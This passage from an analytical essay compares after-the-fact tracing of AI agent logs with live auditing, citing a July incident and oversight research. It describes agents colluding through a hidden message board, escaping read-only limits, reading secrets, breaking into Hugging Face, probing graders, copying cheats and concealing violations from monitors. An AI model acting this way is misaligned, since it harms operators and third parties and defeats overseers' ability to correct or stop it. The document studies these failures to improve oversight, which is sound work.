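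### Duties to keep and duties to delete

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

The EU has postponed these duties. Zhao reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The five coding agents probably fall outside both lists. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection, so even a company covered by the rules need not make its logs tamper-evident. It could meet the six-month minimum with an ordinary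 log that its administrators can edit.

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people demand that a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it. Exceptions include data the company needs for a legal claim. Suppose the test log that B's memory process read contained a customer's name and phone number, and the customer asks the firm to erase them. If the text sits inside the hash chain, removing it makes every later check fail.

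The usual answer is to keep personal data out of the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content and store it separately, putting only a short record with a hash of the content in the chain. The operator can then delete the content or destroy its decryption key without invalidating the chain.

Their key scheme makes this less simple than it sounds. It derives each key from the one above it, using a standard function called HKDF:

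K(t) = HKDF(master secret, batch t)

k(t, i) = HKDF(K(t), event i)

Deleting the key k(t, i) for one event doesn't erase the event, because anyone who holds K(t), the key for the whole batch, can compute k(t, i) again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or replace K(t). With 100 events in a batch, the operator must first re-encrypt the 99 it wants to keep. Even then, an operator that still holds the master secret and a copy of the old encrypted text can regenerate K(t) and recover the erased event. Giving each event its own random key would avoid the problem, but for the million agents those keys would take up another 32 gigabytes a day.

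The remaining hash can also reveal short content. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds and find the match. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which prevent anyone without the secret key from testing guesses. But once the firm destroys that key, nobody can use the hash to check a surviving copy either.

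Some details stay readable after erasure. In the flight recorder, these include the time, the tool and the recorder's identity, which could be enough to identify a customer who contacted the firm at a known moment. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone can link the remaining details to a person.

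B's entry might also repeat the customer's name, and other agents might have copied it from there. A lineage graph is the best way to find those copies, so the firm should search it before destroying any keys. It should also log the deletion as a separate event, with the date and the reason. Otherwise, a later investigator can't tell whether the deletion was a response to a customer's request or an attempt to get rid of A's message.

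### Who gets to look

Separate keys also let an operator show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This works well in a dispute over one email but badly for tracing how an agent picked up a habit, because investigators don't know in advance which events matter, and the operator would be choosing which ones they see.

The July investigators had a broader view than that, but OpenAI still set the investigation's questions and dates and could redact non-public information. Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent, especially since OpenAI could refuse the investigators access next time. The critics also wanted it to cover the earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

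The investigators' published statement answers part of this criticism. As beSpacific (2026) reproduces it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, published by noze, reports that they also state they took no payment from OpenAI for the work. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, but the investigators had seen the redacted material and had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI's version of events. The statement doesn't address the questions that were out of scope. Publishing a hash of the unredacted report alongside the public one would at least let a court that later obtained the full text check that nobody had changed it.

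The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations into the worst ones. The researchers would run the models, search their training data and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and accepts that a narrower one may come first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

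Some evaluators want to work inside the developer before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught the July incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who arrives after training also depends on the checkpoints and training records the developer chose to keep.

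In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions.

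This is a real change from the earlier terms. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, any part of which Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and could not check it against the underlying records.

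OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR's part is the most relevant to tracing a disposition. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample from checkpoints and examine training transcripts and monitoring records, so it could look for the stage at which a habit first appeared, if the habit arose in that run.

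The other agreements limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning. OpenAI uses at least one of these models only internally, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Such a model drove most of the July incident, so the same rule would have kept most of the July investigators' findings from the public. Transluce can still report which access requests OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

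Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction could matter a great deal for tracing an agent's habit, because staff may remember an unrecorded change to the training rewards.

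OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of that promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The dispute sharpened in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Researchers told EconoTimes that the limit may keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). If Meinke is right, the limit would be a particular problem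 for tracing norms. Several training runs contributed to the model behind the July message board, and an evaluator who could see only part of one might never find the run in which agents began leaving each other notes.

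## Whether tracing afterwards can replace auditing while agents act

In live auditing, evaluators inside a company read agents' records while the agents are still running, and can raise the alarm in time for somebody to stop them. The engineer's work so far has been retrospective tracing, which began only after bugs had reached customers. Whether a firm with excellent records can do without live auditing depends on how much damage its agents can do before it finds out what happened.

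### How fast a habit spreads

Some damage is permanent. In July, agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but no investigation can make exposed code secret again. At the software firm, somebody can run the skipped tests late, but nobody can restore a customer's data if a bug has already destroyed the only copy.

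Habits can also spread faster than investigators can read. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted on the July message board within three hours of its first message, so the number of participants doubled roughly every half hour on average. Participation in the attack on Hugging Face also rose quickly, from about 20% of active agents to over 90%, after an agent showed early on July 11 that it could read files on the company's servers.

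A simple model shows what a delay costs:

N(T) = min(K, 2^(T/d))

N is the number of agents that have the habit when somebody stops it, T is the time since the first agent adopted it, d is the doubling time, and K is the number of agents that could adopt it. With K = 1,000, the results are as follows:

| Time until somebody stops the habit | Agents reached if it doubles every half hour | Agents reached if it doubles every day |
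|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 64 | 1 |
| 5.5 hours | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 week | 1,000 | 128 |

If the number of agents with the habit doubles every half hour, the firm has 100 minutes to stop it before it spreads from one agent to ten. Allowing it to reach 100 agents gives the firm only another 100 minutes.

The model overestimates later growth. At the early rate, the July board would have had about 2,800 participants after six hours, but it had 76. Presumably most of the agents inclined to look for such a place had already found it, and more joined when OpenAI launched new runs on July 10 and 11. The model also assumes a single origin. If agents come up with the habit separately, as E did, blocking the messages between them won't stop it.

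Removing the original example of cheating may not help much either. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid in which 94% of coding agents copied an accepted cheating solution after seeing it. They went on cheating on new problems, even after rejection. Agents may be slower to copy a shortcut when nobody has marked it as successful, but a firm's agents can often see which changes passed.

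The last column of the table favours tracing afterwards. The skipping habit took weeks to spread through five agents. At that speed, a firm that reads its logs every few days loses little by waiting, but nobody knows a habit's doubling time before it starts to spread.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had records of its agents' use of the server throughout, and its staff saw parts of the problem several times before they understood it.

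| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using the board a month later |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
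| July 4–5 | The server crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | Staff took the server offline, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the server, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the server | Staff began stopping the runs that day and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

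Another warning came from outside OpenAI's network. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to have read-only access to the web but found a way to write on an obscure German wiki. In mid-June they left about 18,000 posts there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened. If so, OpenAI could stop this sort of behaviour quickly once somebody decided it mattered.

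A record can prevent harm only if somebody reads it, understands it and acts on it. The recording mostly worked, apart from the gaps and altered entries described earlier, but the records were read less consistently. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on its own staff's use of coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. Most alerts therefore came from network activity and a crash, although the agents' reasoning often described plainly what they were doing.

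On June 27, responders correctly identified the message board, but the advice was to let the run continue. A week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The rebuilt server still let agents leave messages.

Even on July 19, responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a protected store, took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and created a new administrator account.

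A signed and anchored log would not have shortened any of these delays, because nobody doubted the records. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists auditability, runtime assurance and interruptibility as separate principles for agents. The July incident is a good argument for separating them, since OpenAI had records it could audit but no reliable way to use them to decide to stop.

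### What hindsight adds

The warnings are much easier to recognise in hindsight. Because ExploitGym is a hacking test, on-call staff who saw agents scanning a network may have thought the test was working as intended. A live check covers problems people have already thought of, and few people would have thought to look for conversations in directory names.

Norms are particularly easy to miss this way because each action can look normal by itself. The firm allows its agents to skip tests known to be flaky, so a monitor watching only C might see nothing wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, points out that agents' planning is spread across many contexts and handovers, so no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. An investigator who has all five agents' logs can line them up and see the label "flaky" spread.

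After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs, and became better at spotting this behaviour because it knew what to look for. It then changed its live monitoring to check agents' reasoning during reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models, and it wants to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. Severe alerts page someone at any hour, and teams are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop runs by agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody responds.

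The rule about pausing may be the most important of these changes. On June 27, the run continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it, but under the new rule staff would need a reason to let it continue.

OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible but a weak test, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the same incident. A page is only a warning, and OpenAI's staff had already received several. Even if the team had stopped everything a day before the break-in, the board would already have been running for more than a day, and agents would have been using holds and inboxes.

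A later case gives a better idea of the delays. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to an OpenAI report about an agent that found a way to reach an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run ended about two and a half hours after that, so almost all of the delay came after human review had begun. If the number of agents with a habit doubled every half hour, the habit could spread from one agent to nearly 50 over the whole delay.

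### The cost of watching everything

A live auditor has to check every run, while an investigator can wait for something to go wrong and read only the relevant records. In the earlier example of a million agents, reading every transcript at a hundredth of the July investigation's price cost $3 million a day. That investigation's entire computing bill, about $400,000, would pay for roughly three hours of this reading. Cheaper monitors would narrow the gap but would probably miss more.

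Staff time for reviewing alerts may run out before the computing budget does. If those agents take a billion actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff get 10,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would keep about 200 people busy full time. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study the same problem in a model of regulators and firms. They find that partial investment in AI monitoring can create a review backlog instead of deterring violations, and that when reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

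Agents may also change their behaviour during a live check because they are being checked. In the coding experiments in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents considered whether they would be caught in 35% of the episodes in which they cheated. In more than a fifth of those episodes, they described code that broke the specification as if it complied. In the preregistered tests, telling agents that somebody would review their work deterred only one of the models, whereas one sentence stating the rule stopped all of them from cheating. The software firm should therefore write "skip only tests on the known-flaky list" into its agents' instructions before it pays for any kind of audit.

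### When the prospect of an audit changes behaviour

Audits can prevent harm without catching anyone if agents behave better because they expect to be audited. Economists have long argued that rare inspections are enough if the penalty is large. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask whether this still holds when the agent can hide what it did.

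The agent in their model chooses between an authorised action and a violation and, if it violates, decides how much effort to put into concealment. In a simplified version, the authorised action is worth 0 and a violation is worth

g − c(x) − a × q(x) × s

Here g is the agent's gain from the violation, x is its effort to conceal the violation, and c(x) is how much that effort reduces its payoff. The company audits a fraction a of runs, an audit finds the violation with probability q(x), and s is the penalty. As x increases, c(x) rises and q(x) falls.

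Suppose the penalty is 20 and an audit finds an unconcealed violation 90% of the time. Concealment itself reduces the agent's payoff by 4 but cuts the chance of detection to 30%.

| Share of runs audited | An agent that gains 5 | An agent that gains 10 | Chance of catching the agent that gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 18% |
| 50% | Follows the rules | Violates and conceals it | 15% |

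More auditing deters the agent with less to gain but leads the other to hide its violations, so the company catches it less often. A company that judged its agents by the share of violators it caught could wrongly conclude its auditing had got worse. If it looked only at the number caught, it might think the problem had nearly gone.

To deter an agent completely, the share of runs audited has to exceed

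(g − c(x)) / (q(x) × s)

for every level of concealment. In the example, a penalty of 20 would require auditing every run to deter the second agent. With a penalty of 200, anything above 10% is enough. But if concealment can erase all the evidence, q(x) is 0 and the agent gains 10 − 4 = 6 however often the company audits and however large the penalty is. The company then has to make concealment more expensive or violations less attractive, for example by giving an agent credit worth more than 6 for stopping and reporting that it can't do the task.

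Rare audits deter every agent in the model under three conditions: evidence survives attempts to conceal it, agents can't find out beforehand whether they will be audited, and the penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward. Gans and Holden argue that evidence of the main violation in July survived the concealment attempts that investigators observed, but the other two conditions were not met. Agents expected disqualification at worst, which is no loss on a task that can't be solved honestly. The grader was also fixed in advance, so agents could benefit from studying it. Some agents left scripts that sent information about the grader to the board after the agents had submitted their answers, and one script revealed the start of the command that ran the grader.

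This gives an argument for tracing that doesn't depend on cost. If a company chooses which runs to investigate only after they finish, agents can't find out during a run whether it will be investigated. Independent records satisfy the condition about evidence because agents can't erase them. So the threat of a later investigation could, in principle, replace some live auditing.

The penalty is the weak point. A model in training can be penalized with a lower score, which changes its weights. But the firm's five agents have fixed weights, and A's run is long over by the time the engineer finds its message. A threat in the instructions might still influence the agents, but the experiments above suggest that such threats often fail. Gans and Holden also assume that agents understand the odds of an audit and weigh them correctly, which nobody has shown for real agents. They acknowledge that a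 nominal penalty need not change how an agent ranks its options.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) shows in a related model that penalising some detected cheating during training, but not enough of it, can make concealed cheating the most rewarding choice. A developer that trains agents against its live monitor may therefore get agents whose misbehaviour the monitor can no longer detect.

### Reading the log as it grows

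A firm doesn't have to choose one method for every action, since live auditors and investigators can use the same records at different times.

Actions that nobody can undo should wait for approval. In one mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary tests on runs from July, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The software firm would need such a check before releasing code to customers, but not before posting a message about flaky tests.

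For everything else, a program can read the log continuously and compare the agents with one another. It could look for any new label, phrase or type of file name that more agents use every hour, rather than for known offences. It might have flagged "flaky" at the firm or the "zz" prefix in July without anybody first deciding that either was harmful. Most fast-growing habits will be harmless, so somebody still has to judge them, but one alert about a habit is easier to handle than hundreds about single actions.

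The program may not need to read everything. If it reads a random tenth of the agents and always recognises the habit, it has a 90% chance of detecting it once 22 agents have it. If the number of agents with the habit doubles every half hour, it grows from one to 22 in a little over two hours. Reading every agent could reveal the habit from the start, but would take ten times as much reading. If the number doubles daily, reaching 22 takes about four and a half days, and that delay may be acceptable if the harm is reversible.

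Investigators can then randomly sample finished runs, trace any habit they find, and use what they learn to write a new live check. Running that check over the old logs would show how long the habit had existed.

Tracing afterwards and auditing while agents act both fail if agents can tamper with the records being read. Rein argues that current agents still leave plenty of evidence, but that companies should treat transcripts as untrusted input and protect logging systems as critical security infrastructure. A model that checks transcripts for signs of trouble could encounter an instruction that an agent planted there.

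Reading agents' reasoning, whether during or after they act, isn't enough to catch every violation. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents recommended suppliers that lacked a required certificate. In 4% of 6,743 violations, their reasoning never mentioned the rule. The two models with the highest share of these violations ranked second and fourth for following the rules overall, so a model that usually follows rules isn't necessarily easy to audit. Checking the outcome, such as whether the supplier had the certificate, would catch these cases.

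### Measuring how far one can stand in for the other

Early versions of some of the tests needed to compare live auditing with tracing already exist. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) presents a prototype that measures how well monitors catch agents doing side tasks, and proposes using such results to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. Researchers would also have to measure delay.

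They could feed the July records to a monitor in the order the agents produced them. The results would show when the monitor first raised an alarm, how many agents had the habit by then, and how many false alarms it raised on ordinary runs. The monitor's developers should use only cases from before July, such as the German wiki and the message board in May, so that it doesn't benefit from hindsight. Companies should also time each step separately in real incidents, from the first recorded sign to the first alert, the correct explanation and the end of the run, because a faster monitor is of little use if most of the delay comes after the alert.

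To test whether training has taught agents to hide from a monitor, *Fixed or just hidden?* proposes keeping a second monitor out of training. The second monitor should catch open cheating as often as the first and concealed cheating more often. Both read the same random sample of runs, and researchers look only at the runs that just one monitor flags. Without concealment, each monitor should flag about half of these. If the second monitor flagged 15 out of 20, a split at least that lopsided in its favour would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the agents would probably be concealing something.

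The most direct comparison would extend the planted-habit test described earlier. Some groups of agents would get only live auditing, others only tracing and repair, and the rest both. Researchers would count how many agents picked up the habit, how much permanent damage it caused, and how often it came back in a fresh group after the repair. If the groups with only tracing suffered little permanent damage, a firm could rely on tracing for habits of that kind. If the habit kept coming back in the groups with only live auditing, the auditors were stopping individual agents without removing the cause.
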